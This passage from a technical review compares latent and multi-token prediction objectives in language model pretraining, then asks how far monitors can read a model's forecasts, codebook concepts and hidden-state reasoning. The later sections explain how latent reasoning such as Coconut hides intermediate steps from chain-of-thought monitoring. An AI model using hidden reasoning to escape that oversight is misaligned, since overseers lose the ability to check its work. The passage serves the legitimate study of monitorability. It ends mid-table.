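The heads predict their tokens independently, so they can't express how those tokens depend on each other. If "She moved to" continues with "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half, one head gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each, and the next head does the same for "York" and "Angeles". Each head's probabilities are correct for its position, but combining them makes "New Angeles" as likely as "New York".

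Gloeckle and colleagues found that the benefit depends on model size. For each head they added, they removed a layer from the shared transformer to keep the number of parameters the same. Small models trained this way on code did worse than ordinary ones, but a 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, another test of short Python programs. On six standard language benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model that predicted two tokens only matched ordinary training, and one that predicted four did slightly worse.

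DeepSeek (2024) used a chained version to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Each added module receives the previous module's vector and the embedding of the true next token. It merges them with a linear projection, passes the result through its own transformer layer, and uses the shared output head to predict one token further. In the example, the module receives "New", so it can predict "York". DeepSeek-V3 has only one such module. Developers can discard it after training, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes using it for speculative decoding instead. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's test of the module's benefit did not account for the training time the module adds.

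### A bag of words, or a model that reads backwards

In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) use a single added head to predict a summary of the text that follows the next token. They call this Future Summary Prediction and try two kinds of summary.

The simpler one is a bag of words, which records the tokens that occur in a future window and ignores their order. At "Thanks", the next token is "for" and the bag contains "all", "the" and "fish". The head outputs a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and a sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each score into a probability that the token will appear. With $a_i = 1$ for tokens in the bag and 0 for the rest, the loss is

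$$L_{\text{bag}} = -\sum_i w_i\bigl[a_i \log \sigma(z_i) + (1-a_i)\log(1-\sigma(z_i))\bigr]$$

The weight $w_i$ gives distinctive words more influence than common ones. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) explores a related target, the next bag of tokens.

In the Path-Star task, a model must choose the correct arm of a graph. With two arms of length eight, ordinary training got 45% of the paths right, multi-token prediction with four added heads got 48%, and the bag-of-words model got 100%. The bag-of-words target includes the far end of the arm, which was beyond the range of the four heads.

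A bag also contains words unrelated to the current sentence. Mahajan and colleagues tested this with sequences made of unrelated groups, each listing three siblings and then their parent. Predicting the parent helps a model learn which siblings belong together, but tokens from later groups are noise. Predicting the bag sped up learning only when there were few groups, and the benefit disappeared above six.

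Their other summary is meant to filter out this noise. They train a second language model of the same size on text in reverse order, so that it predicts each token from everything after it. Let $r_{t+2}$ be its final hidden state after it has read from the end of the text back to $x_{t+2}$. The main model's added head, $A$, must predict this vector from the text so far:

$$L_{\text{summary}} = \lVert A(x_{1:t}) - r_{t+2} \rVert^2$$

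The reverse model uses $r_{t+2}$ to predict $x_{t+1}$, so its training favours information in the future text that helps predict the next token. With $r_{t+2}$ as the target, models learned the sibling task faster for every number of groups.

The main model also cannot lower this loss by collapsing the target, because the target comes from a separate model. But Dinh and Vo's averaging problem remains when several continuations are plausible.

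### Gains from the same data at twice the compute

Mahajan and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. On the mathematics and code tests, a problem counts as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is correct. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions, and HumanEval+ is a stricter version of HumanEval. The multi-token and DeepSeek-style models each have one added head.

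| Training | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 71.8 | 53.1 | 71.6 | 34.2 | 65.7 | 47.8 |
| Multi-token prediction | 73.6 | 55.2 | 67.8 | 30.9 | 67.2 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-style module | 61.7 | 42.6 | 70.4 | 33.5 | 67.8 | 52.6 |
| Bag of words, 12 tokens | 73.7 | 56.2 | 69.9 | 33.1 | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Bag of words, 100 tokens | 66.2 | 45.9 | 71.4 | 33.1 | 67.1 | 50.0 |
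| Reverse model's state | 76.6 | 55.9 | 70.5 | 35.1 | 68.3 | 54.1 |

The reverse-model target averages 60.1 across the six tests, compared with 57.4 for ordinary training and 58.1 for multi-token prediction. Its advantage over ordinary training comes mostly from ARC-Easy and HumanEval+. The longer bag lowers scores on ARC, although it was meant to capture more of the future text.

The reported standard errors probably understate the uncertainty. Most of the ARC errors are 0.000 over three seeds, and three separately pretrained models would be unlikely to agree so closely. The seeds probably varied only how the trained models sampled their answers, so the table may reflect only one training run per method.

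The method also roughly doubles the training compute, because the reverse model is as large as the main one and trains for as many steps. Mahajan and colleagues leave this extra compute out of their comparison, as is common when a larger project can reuse a trained teacher, and argue that data is now scarcer than compute. But they gave none of the baselines the doubled compute, which could have been used for a larger model or a second pass through the data. The results show that the method gets more from the same text, but not whether it is the best use of a fixed compute budget.

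The paper also tests training with scarce text, using 20 passes over 50 billion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter models. The reverse-model target and the multi-token methods all beat ordinary training on average, but the reverse-model target was only competitive with the multi-token methods. At 3 billion parameters and 250 billion tokens, the reverse-model target raised GSM8K from 41.0% to 43.6% and left MATH, MBPP and HumanEval+ within half a point of ordinary training. The DeepSeek-style model was best on four of the six tests at that size.

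As with NextLat, the larger model became slightly worse at predicting the next token. The token loss rose from 0.933 to 0.937 on one held-out dataset and from 1.354 to 1.363 on another.

### LightMTP's target and its small head

A model can also supply its own summaries. In October 2026, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, described a design that predicts the model's own middle-layer states a few tokens ahead. Their main models have 24 layers and about 1.4 billion parameters. The head takes the final hidden state $h_t$ and predicts the layer-16 vector at a later position, which I write as $m_{t+k}$:

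$$L_{\text{latent}} = 1 - \cos\bigl(g(h_t),\ m_{t+k}\bigr)$$

The usual distance is $k = 4$. As in NextLat, a stop-gradient holds the target fixed. Unlike NextLat's small network, the head doesn't receive the tokens in between, so it has to anticipate them.

The single-target version predicts only the vector four tokens ahead. That vector can also contain information about the tokens in between, because attention has mixed it in. The concatenated version predicts all four vectors at once and adds up their losses.

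The head is small because it is a two-layer network that outputs a vector. Each hidden state has 1,536 components, so two matrices of 1,536 by 1,536 make 4.7 million parameters. Predicting four vectors requires a second matrix four times as wide, for a total of 11.8 million. A DeepSeek-style module uses 4.7 million parameters to merge its two inputs and another 28.3 million for its transformer layer. Three of these modules, which together with the output head cover the same four positions, have 99.1 million parameters.

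The small head also keeps the extra training compute low. Czinczoll and colleagues gave each model 12 training tokens for every parameter they counted, or 8.76 billion tokens for ordinary training, 8.81 billion for single-target LightMTP and 9.95 billion for the DeepSeek-style model. Per token, single-target LightMTP took about 4% more GPU time than ordinary training, and the DeepSeek-style model took about 34% more. LightMTP avoids much of this extra time because it doesn't score every word in the vocabulary for each extra target.

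### The comparison with equal heads

Czinczoll and colleagues also trained a version of Future Summary Prediction with LightMTP's two-layer head and cosine loss. This version has the same number of added parameters as single-target LightMTP, so the main remaining difference is whether the target comes from a reverse model or from the model itself.

In the table, LAMBADA measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage when that word depends on earlier context, and lower perplexity is better. CORE is an average over 22 benchmarks. For GSM8K and MBPP, the model has five attempts. The MBPP models had some Python in their pretraining data and were trained further on the task.

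| Training | Added parameters, millions | GPU-hours | LAMBADA perplexity | CORE, % | GSM8K, % | MBPP, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 0 | 24.5 | 16.00 | 40.4 | 42.0 | 11.4 |
| Independent heads, one layer each | 84.9 | 37.9 | 18.66 | 39.3 | 41.5 | 13.2 |
| Independent output matrices | 151.0 | 37.9 | 18.13 | 39.9 | 41.9 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-style modules | 99.1 | 37.4 | 31.49 | 35.8 | 39.2 | 2.5 |
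| Future summary, reverse model | 4.7 | about 57 | 15.57 | 40.3 | 41.2 | 15.6 |
| LightMTP, single target | 4.7 | 25.6 | 16.28 | 40.1 | 43.8 | 12.6 |
| LightMTP, concatenated | 11.8 | 26.2 | 16.35 | 40.3 | 43.6 | 16.4 |

About 24.5 of the 57 GPU-hours go to pretraining the reverse model, assuming this takes as many GPU-hours as ordinary training. The other 32.3 go to training the main model, which needs the reverse model's vectors throughout.

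With equal heads, most of the differences in accuracy are small. The reverse-model target is better on LAMBADA and MBPP, and LightMTP is better on GSM8K. The three-point gap on MBPP is fewer than three of the 90 problems. For the GSM8K score, an answer counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the output. When Czinczoll and colleagues required the proper answer format, the two scored 5.0% and 5.7%, a difference within the variation between seeds. Neither beat ordinary training on CORE. The clear difference is in GPU time, since LightMTP does about as well with less than half as much.

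The gap is larger on Countdown, the number puzzle that Teoh and colleagues also used. 12-layer models solved 46.4% of the puzzles with ordinary training, 55.5% with single-target LightMTP, and 34.9% with the reverse-model version. But the reverse-model version became unstable late in training on two of three seeds, and its best seed reached 47.7%. The reverse target therefore looks less reliable on this task, at least with settings not tuned for it.

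This test does not overturn the results at 8 billion parameters. Mahajan and colleagues used a full transformer layer as the head, trained it with a squared error, and used over a hundred times as much text. Their gains were also mixed at 3 billion parameters, so the method may need a larger model.

The results also don't show that vectors are better targets than tokens. LightMTP's head has 4.7 million parameters, while its token-predicting competitors have heads 7 to 32 times as large. Without a token-predicting model whose head is as small as LightMTP's, we can't tell whether the milder effect on next-token prediction comes from the latent target or just from the smaller head. On Countdown, the largest token heads did slightly better than LightMTP, scoring 58.9% against 56.7% when both had an eight-token horizon. The DeepSeek-style baseline also uses three modules and an extra-loss weight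 of 1, whereas DeepSeek used one module and lowered the weight from 0.3 to 0.1.

### Two levels of prediction in HiLP

Shi and colleagues built Hierarchical Latent Prediction (HiLP) on NextLat by adding a coarser prediction. The lower level consists of the hidden states $h_t$, and the upper level consists of the summaries $u_t$, which the attention module computes from the last four hidden states. The upper network uses $u_t$ to predict $u_{t+4}$, which summarizes the next four hidden states, $h_{t+1}$ to $h_{t+4}$.

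HiLP keeps NextLat's three losses and adds the last two in this table:

| Loss | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | The prediction from $h_t$ with the actual token | 1.0 |
| Hidden state | Predicted and true values of $h$ | 10.0 |
| Token distribution | The output head's probabilities from predicted and true values of $h$ | 0.1 |
| Upper summary | Predicted and true values of $u_{t+4}$ | 1.0 |
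| Combined next token | A prediction from $h_t$ and $u_t$ together with the actual token | 0.5 |

The combined prediction has its own output head. A stop-gradient keeps the loss on this prediction from changing the hidden states, so that loss trains only the head and the attention module. Developers discard both, so the upper level can improve the finished model only through the loss on $u_{t+4}$, whose gradient passes back through $u_t$ into the transformer.

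The combined loss presumably also helps keep $u_t$ from collapsing, but it may not help much. If $h_t$ already supports the best possible next-token prediction, the combined head can predict just as well without $u_t$. Measuring how much the summaries vary between texts would show whether they collapse.

In Shi and colleagues' comparison of 1-billion-parameter models, HiLP's gain over NextLat on HumanEval is little more than one problem. The comparison is also not matched for capacity, because HiLP adds about 200 million parameters during training and NextLat adds about 19 million. HiLP trains at 65% of the speed of ordinary training, compared with 83% for NextLat and 49% for multi-token prediction with four heads.

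The upper level helps more with distant predictions, as intended. On code, agreement with the main model rose from 23% to 34% for the eighth drafted token, but was slightly lower than NextLat's for the third.

Standard generation has no added latency, but Shi and colleagues mention that developers could keep the combined head and accept slower generation for better accuracy. In that case $u_t$ would help determine the output, and the path would be used at run time.

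### Reading the forecasts

If developers kept the added heads, an outsider could use them to read the model's predictions about upcoming text. Multi-token heads are the easiest to read, because each one lists likely tokens for a given position. A bag-of-words head is nearly as easy, and gives the probability that each word will appear soon, over a window that can be much longer. It might show that "delete" and "backup" are both likely within the next 100 tokens, but that output would fit both a plan to delete the backup and a plan to make a backup before deleting anything. The weighting of distinctive words could also distort the probabilities, so a monitor would have to check them against actual text.

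The reverse model's vector is harder to read because the model's output head only turns $r_{t+2}$ into a prediction of $x_{t+1}$, the token that the main model already predicts. To learn about the later text, a reader would have to train a probe on the vectors. HiLP's summary has the same problem, since its combined head also predicts only the next token.

LightMTP's forecast is in a more useful format because it approximates a vector from the model's own layer 16. A probe that already detects sarcasm in that layer could, in principle, indicate whether the text will be sarcastic four tokens later. Nobody has tested this, and the probe would have to rely on the vector's direction alone, since the cosine loss doesn't train its length. Like the probes in the NextLat experiments, all these heads learn how existing texts continue, so anyone using them for monitoring would have to check them again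 after fine-tuning.

The interpretability tests so far are modest, and Shi and colleagues report none for HiLP. Mahajan and colleagues examined the reverse model's attention in the sibling task. Its last layer mostly linked tokens within the same group, and three of its attention heads did so cleanly. This suggests that the summaries keep the groups separate, but attention patterns do not show what information a vector contains. Mahajan and colleagues leave linear probes and interventions on the hidden states to future work.

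Czinczoll and colleagues fit linear probes to predict tokens up to 20 places ahead from each model's final hidden state. Ordinary models already hold much of the information about these later tokens, as *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) also observes. LightMTP made later tokens moderately easier to predict than ordinary training did. Independent output matrices gave the largest improvement two to five tokens ahead, but predictions were worse than with ordinary training from the twelfth token on.

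To compare the methods, Czinczoll and colleagues divide the drop in next-token performance by the gain in the probes' accuracy. This ratio is about a hundred times higher for the reverse-model and DeepSeek-style versions than for the best LightMTP version. However, a method that barely affects next-token prediction can have a low ratio even if the probes gain little. Concatenated LightMTP's ratio is close to zero because it matches ordinary training on next-token prediction to three decimal places. When Czinczoll and colleagues added a penalty that spreads out the layer-16 vectors, later tokens became easier to read, but the single-target model's LAMBADA perplexity rose from 16.28 to 17.53.

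## NCP-ArchPreview: a latent pathway that stays in the running model

Unlike the three designs in the previous section, NCP-ArchPreview cannot generate text without its latent pathway. It predicts a vector for the next four tokens and uses that vector to help choose each of them. Its developers call the vector a "concept", meaning an average of four internal vectors. It need not match any idea a person would name.

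The Intern-NCP team, from Shanghai AI Lab and the LUMIA Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, released the model in September 2026. It has 8.9 billion parameters, and the team pretrained it on 5.73 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as Mahajan and colleagues used for their largest models. Next-concept prediction comes from an earlier design, ConceptLM. Liu, Song and colleagues trained ConceptLM from scratch at sizes up to 1.5 billion parameters in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026).

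### One pass through the model

NCP-ArchPreview adapts the architecture of OLMo-3-7B, a fully open language model with 32 layers. The first 16 layers serve as a token encoder and the last 16 as a token decoder, with a new 8-layer concept module between them.

The encoder turns each token into a vector $h_t$ with 4,096 components. (Here $h_t$ is a middle-layer vector, not the final hidden state.) The model then averages each group of four:

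$$c_m = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(h_{4m-3} + h_{4m-2} + h_{4m-1} + h_{4m})$$

The model cuts $c_m$ into 32 segments of 128 components. Each segment has its own codebook, a list of 128 learned vectors called entries, and the model finds the entry closest to the segment. This step, called vector quantisation, only trains the codebooks. The concept module predicts $c_m$ from the unquantised averages $c_1$ to $c_{m-1}$.

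For this prediction, 32 heads each give a weight $\pi$ to every entry in one codebook. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the predicted segment is the weighted average of the entries:

$$\hat c_m^{\,s} = \sum_{n=1}^{128} \pi_{m,n}^{s}\, e_n^{s}$$

If a codebook had only two entries, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the predicted segment would be $(0.7, 0.3)$. A single chosen entry would be easier to interpret, but gradients can't pass through a hard choice. The 32 segments together form $\hat c_m$. The model adds this vector to the encoder's vectors at four positions, and the decoder and output head turn the results into token predictions.

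During training, the model processes the whole text at once, so adding a prediction too early would leak the answer. For example, the average $c_1$ contains information from all of "Thanks for all the". If the model added a prediction based on $c_1$ at "Thanks", where it has to predict "for", it could copy the word. The model therefore shifts the predictions so that each one first appears when the group it is based on is complete. The table shows this for "Thanks for all the fish and chips last night", with one token per word.

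| Last token read | Token to predict | Concept prediction added | Groups it is based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | for | none | |
| for | all | none | |
| all | the | none | |
| the | fish | $\hat c_2$ | first |
| fish | and | $\hat c_2$ | first |
| and | chips | $\hat c_2$ | first |
| chips | last | $\hat c_2$ | first |
| last | night | $\hat c_3$ | first and second |

So $\hat c_2$ forecasts "fish and chips last" and helps predict exactly those four tokens. When the model predicts "last", the forecast is three tokens old, but the token path has already processed "fish and chips".

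The model also has connections that ordinary transformers lack. Within each module, a layer can receive a learned mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. Similar mixtures run from the encoder to both the concept module and the decoder, and from the concept module's layers to the decoder. This concept-to-decoder connection uses the same shift but bypasses the codebooks.

### What each loss trains

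The total loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{NTP}} + \alpha L_{\text{NCP}} + \beta L_{\text{VQ}}$$

$L_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss. The other two, with $\mathrm{sg}$ marking a stop-gradient, $M$ the number of groups and $d_m^s$ the entry closest to segment $s$ of $c_m$, are

$$L_{\text{NCP}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=2}^{M} \lVert \hat c_m - \mathrm{sg}(c_m)\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{VQ}} = \frac{1}{32M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{s=1}^{32} \lVert \mathrm{sg}(c_m^s) - d_m^s\rVert^2$$

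| Loss | What it compares | Weights it trains |
|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{NTP}}$ | The token prediction with the actual token | All of them, including the concept path |
| $L_{\text{NCP}}$ | The predicted concept with the actual average | The concept module, its heads, the codebooks and the encoder |
| $L_{\text{VQ}}$ | Each segment with its closest entry | The codebooks only |

Because of the stop-gradient, the concept loss reaches the encoder only through the earlier groups, so it pushes the encoder towards encodings of "Thanks for all the" that help predict the next group's average. Liu and colleagues' formula for ConceptLM has no stop-gradient on this target and weights all three losses equally.

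All three losses move the codebook entries. $L_{\text{VQ}}$ alone would place each entry at the centre of a cluster of similar text segments, but every predicted concept is a blend of entries, so the other two losses also move them to wherever the blends work best. An entry may therefore be a poor summary of the segments closest to it.

Codebooks can also collapse, with most segments matching the same few entries. This happened often in Liu and colleagues' early experiments when they placed the concept layers before the first token layer. They fixed it by passing the entries through a small nonlinear network, after which the model used nearly all of them.

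### A better model that is also a larger one

The Intern-NCP team compared their model with the released OLMo-3-7B at the end of two training stages. The first stage used the 5.73 trillion tokens, and the second added 100 billion more from a different data mixture.

| | Average of 26 benchmarks | GSM8K, % | Code average, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, first stage | 46.59 | 39.27 | 25.15 |
| NCP-ArchPreview, first stage | 49.04 | 45.26 | 27.79 |
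| OLMo-3-7B, second stage | 56.98 | 79.68 | 39.42 |
| NCP-ArchPreview, second stage | 57.57 | 83.02 | 38.77 |

In the first training stage, NCP-ArchPreview reached OLMo-3-7B's final loss after 51.3% of the tokens and finished with a loss 0.091 lower. In the second stage, its average lead across 26 benchmarks shrank from 2.45 points to 0.59, and it fell behind on code. Those benchmarks do not include TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge used in a separate experiment. NCP-ArchPreview scored 40.3% on TriviaQA after the first stage, compared with 48.5% for OLMo-3-7B.

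This comparison can't show how much latent prediction helps, because NCP-ArchPreview has eight more layers and nearly two billion more parameters. The extra layers are in the concept module, which processes one vector for every four tokens, so together they use about as much compute as two ordinary layers. The whole model is therefore the size of a 40-layer transformer but uses about as much compute as a 34-layer one.

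The team therefore trained ordinary models with 32, 34 and 40 layers on the first 200 billion tokens, using the same recipe. NCP-ArchPreview had a clearly lower training loss than the 32-layer and 34-layer models, and it approached the loss of the 40-layer model with 85% of the computation. The design therefore needs less computation to use the extra parameters, but a plain transformer of the same size still predicted tokens at least as well. The comparison covers only 3.5% of the full training run and includes no benchmarks.

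The measured savings can be larger than the layer count suggests. Liu and colleagues added two concept layers to Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on 9.6 billion more tokens. Training took 71 hours, compared with 80 hours for a version with two ordinary layers added, and a question-answering test took 86 minutes instead of 99. They attribute most of the difference to moving less data in and out of memory. Accuracy improved only slightly, averaging 47.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 47.2% for the version with ordinary layers and 47.5% for the original model after the same extra training.

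### How much comes from predicting concepts

The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* describes a series of runs that add one component at a time to the 32-layer model. The concept module lowered the training loss, the extra connections lowered it again, and the concept loss lowered it a little further. So the module provided part of the benefit even without being trained to predict anything about the next group.

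Runs with smaller models put numbers on this. In a 1-billion-parameter version, the extra connections lowered the token loss by 0.032 after 150 billion tokens, at almost no cost in computation. These connections have nothing to do with latent prediction, and developers could add them to any transformer. At the 3-billion scale, the team gave the ordinary model the same connections, which makes this the cleanest test of the concept path:

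| Model | Average token loss | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with extra connections | 2.3805 | baseline |
| The same, with multi-token prediction | 2.3739 | +15.6% |
| NCP-ArchPreview | 2.3707 | −0.6% |
| NCP-ArchPreview, with multi-token prediction | 2.3664 | +15.0% |

The concept path lowered the loss by about 0.01, or 1% in perplexity, with no additional computation. This is a larger reduction than multi-token prediction achieved with 15% more computation. The extra connections lowered the loss about three times as much, but that was in the smaller model and over a different stretch of training. The concept model again has more parameters than the ordinary one.

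Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of the losses by keeping the architecture fixed. A 160-million-parameter ConceptLM trained on 30 billion tokens averaged 39.6% on nine benchmarks with the token loss alone and 40.3% with all three losses. Adding only the concept loss gave 39.5%, and adding only the codebook loss gave 39.8%. Perplexity on web text was 12.64 both with the token loss alone and with all three. Differences this small could come from random variation between runs, so the evidence that the latent loss itself helps is weak.

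The team also estimated from scaling experiments that OLMo-3 needs 1.74 times as much computation as NCP-ArchPreview to reach the same validation loss. The largest of these experiments used about 1/2,000 of the full model's computation. As in the main comparison, the estimated saving comes from the whole design, not just from concept prediction.

### What the codebook shows an inspector

The codebooks have 32 × 128 = 4,096 entries, few enough to examine one by one. For each entry, an inspector could collect the groups of tokens whose segments lie closest to it and look for a common theme. If one entry matched mostly food and another mostly apologies, the weights in $\hat c_m$ would be a readable forecast of the next four tokens.

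Nothing in training makes the entries work this way. Each one covers only 128 of the 4,096 components, so an idea such as food could be spread over many codebooks and show up only in a combination of entries. There are $128^{32}$ possible combinations, or about $10^{67}$, too many to list. Every group also has exactly four tokens, whatever the text means. Adding two words to the start of the example would move "chips" into the next group, so the phrase "fish and chips" could match different entries.

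The finished model also blends entries instead of choosing among them, and a blend can carry much more information than a choice. In the two-entry example, the first weight can be any number between 0 and 1, so the decoder could use it as a continuous signal. In the real model, 128 entries in a space of 128 dimensions can generally be blended in 127 independent ways. Over 32 segments that makes 4,064, almost as many as the vector's 4,096 components. The codebooks limit how far the prediction can move, but barely restrict its direction.

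A blend would still be easy to read if one entry had nearly all the weight, but the averaging problem that Dinh and Vo describe pushes the model toward mixing entries. After "Thanks for all the", the next group might be "fish and chips last" or "help you gave me", and the best prediction lies between the two. The weights look like the probabilities of each entry, but training never compares them with how often each entry is the closest match. An inspector would have to check whether a weight of 0.7 corresponds to roughly a 70% chance.

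Even a perfectly labelled codebook would cover only part of what reaches the decoder. The connections from the concept module's layers bypass the codebook, and the token path carries the encoder's own vectors. If an inspector found an entry for food and set its weight to zero, the decoder could still get the same information from either route. In the 1-billion-parameter runs, the loss was only 0.005 higher with just the connections within modules than with the full set, which suggests that developers could remove the bypass with little effect on the loss. The token path would have to stay, because the model can't work without it.

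It is also unclear what the concept module receives when the model generates text. In training, it always receives averages computed from real text. During generation, according to the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, the model feeds its earlier predicted concepts back in. If these predictions replace the averages, one concept can influence the next without passing through a written token, and the argument of Korbak and colleagues that long reasoning must go through the text no longer fully applies. If the module instead keeps averaging the tokens the model has written, information passes through at most 40 layers before the next token, compared with 32 in OLMo-3-7B. The team released the inference code, so a reader could check which is true.

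### Changing the concept path

The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* includes no analysis of what the codebook entries mean and no attempt to steer the model by changing a chosen concept. Liu and colleagues counted how often ConceptLM used each of its entries, which shows that the codebooks did not collapse but not what the entries mean. The ablations use separate models trained without the concept path, so they don't show how the finished model would behave if someone switched that path off.

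The closest thing to an intervention is a fine-tuning experiment. After the first stage, the Intern-NCP team trained only the codebooks and the prediction heads, about 17 million parameters, and froze the rest of the model. They compared this with training the whole model and with using LoRA to train the same number of parameters. LoRA adds a small number of trainable weights to a frozen model.

| Training after the first stage | Code average, % | Mathematics average, % | TriviaQA, % |
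|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 30.6 | 40.3 |
| Codebooks and heads only | 32.7 | 34.8 | 49.5 |
| LoRA | 31.4 | 33.7 | 57.8 |
| Whole model | 28.4 | 36.7 | 58.3 |

Training only the codebooks and heads changed the average on general benchmarks by less than half a point. Since everything else was frozen, the gains must have come through the predicted concepts. The decoder therefore uses these concepts, and changing them can shift the model's behaviour substantially.

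This is still far from control over a named concept. If each head is a single matrix, as in ConceptLM, the heads contain 16.8 million of the trained parameters and the codebooks 0.5 million. So most of the change could be in how the model weights the entries, and the team did not examine which entries gained or lost weight. Fine-tuning also needed thousands of examples of the desired behaviour, whereas an overseer would want to change one entry and know the result in advance.

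A second experiment shows that concepts contain some information about upcoming text. The team added the concept vector from the last complete group to the inputs of a separate model that drafts up to 16 tokens at a time for speculative decoding. The average number of tokens accepted per round rose from 5.93 to 6.18. The drafter already received five of the main model's internal vectors, so this modest gain fits the view that much of a concept's information is also available from the token path.

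Other developers have designed concept layers to be readable or to use explicit concepts. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe a model whose predictions must pass through concepts that people can understand. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* proposes CoCoMix, which combines next-token training with the prediction of continuous concepts. The codebook in NCP-ArchPreview is meant to help predict text, and any readable meaning would be a by-product.

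## Models that reason in hidden states: how much a monitor can still read

NCP-ArchPreview uses its latent path to help choose each token but still outputs a token at every step, whereas latent reasoning models can take several steps in a row without outputting any. Studies of these models give the closest evidence of what a monitor loses when a run-time latent path replaces words, although most of the models are small and built for research.

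### Coconut and its successors

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), the best-known design for reasoning in hidden states. During latent reasoning, Coconut uses its final hidden state $h_t$ as the next input, in place of a token's embedding, and writes no token.

This lets a late layer's result return to the first layer without passing through a word, a route that Korbak and colleagues argue standard transformers lack. The route can also carry much more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a hidden state with 2,048 components stored at 16 bits each can hold up to 32,768 bits.

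In an example from *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026), Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. To find her total time, a model that reasons in writing would write $10 \times 3 = 30$, $5 \times 8 = 40$ and $30 + 40 = 70$. Coconut's output contains a marker that opens latent reasoning, a marker that closes it, and the answer. Between the markers, the model takes six steps that produce no text, so someone reading the output can't check how it got to 70.

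To train Coconut, developers start with a model that writes out its reasoning and replace the written steps with latent ones, one at a time, until none remain. CODI, a later method, trains one network to solve problems with either written or latent steps. It pushes the hidden state just before the answer in the latent version towards the corresponding state in the written version. This resembles the latent losses in the hybrids, except that the latent steps stay in the finished model. SIM-CoT adds a decoder to CODI and trains it to reconstruct each written step from the matching latent step.

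### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do between readable points. It treats the model as a circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers, and measures the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. A chain ends when it reaches something a person can read, such as a written token.

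Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Multiplying four pairs of numbers has a depth of 1, and adding the four products has a depth of 2, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding $n$ numbers has a depth of $\log_2 n$, rounded up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies a simple nonlinear function, for a depth of 2. The second also adds four numbers, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

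The exact definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, hidden states of $d$ components and a text of $S$ tokens:

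$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

For Llama 3.1 405B and a text of 1,024 tokens, this gives $126 \times (56 + 10 + 17) = 10{,}458$. As the model writes out more reasoning, the depth grows only slowly, with $\log_2 S$, because each written token ends the chain. If the model reasoned as Coconut does, each latent step would add another full pass, and a thousand steps would bring the depth to about 10.5 million.

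A hybrid with a training-only latent path has the same depth as an ordinary transformer of the same shape. But depth measures only how much hidden reasoning a model has room for. Sheffield and colleagues count the depth as unchanged even when developers train a model to combine several written steps into a single pass. If a latent loss had a similar effect, the depth wouldn't change either.

### Latent steps that the model doesn't need

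Models may also fail to use the hidden reasoning steps available to them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B with both Coconut and CODI. They used school arithmetic problems from GSM8k-Aug and logic puzzles from PrOntoQA and ProsQA, in which the model must follow a chain of "every A is a B" facts.

They then cut the latent reasoning short by inserting the closing marker early. On the logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no latent steps as with all of them. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47 to 98% of it before their answers settled.

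This result challenges Hao and colleagues' explanation of why Coconut does well on such puzzles. They argue that a latent step can hold several possible next steps at once, which lets the model search many branches in parallel. With GPT-2 Small, Coconut solved 98.0% of ProsQA, compared with 74.2% for written reasoning and 76.0% for answering directly. But Coconut had also trained on worked solutions, which the direct-answer model never saw. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer in all three ways, Coconut's latent steps gave no advantage over answering directly on either set of puzzles.

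*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) added a control for the feedback. Its "pause" model follows Coconut's training schedule, but its six extra positions contain learned placeholder tokens instead of hidden states fed back from the previous step. The researchers also trained a Coconut variant that mixed up the stages of the schedule. The table shows the accuracy of the GPT-2 Small models before and after their latent steps or pause tokens were removed.

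| Model | ProsQA, % | ProsQA, steps removed, % | GSM8K, % | GSM8K, steps removed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
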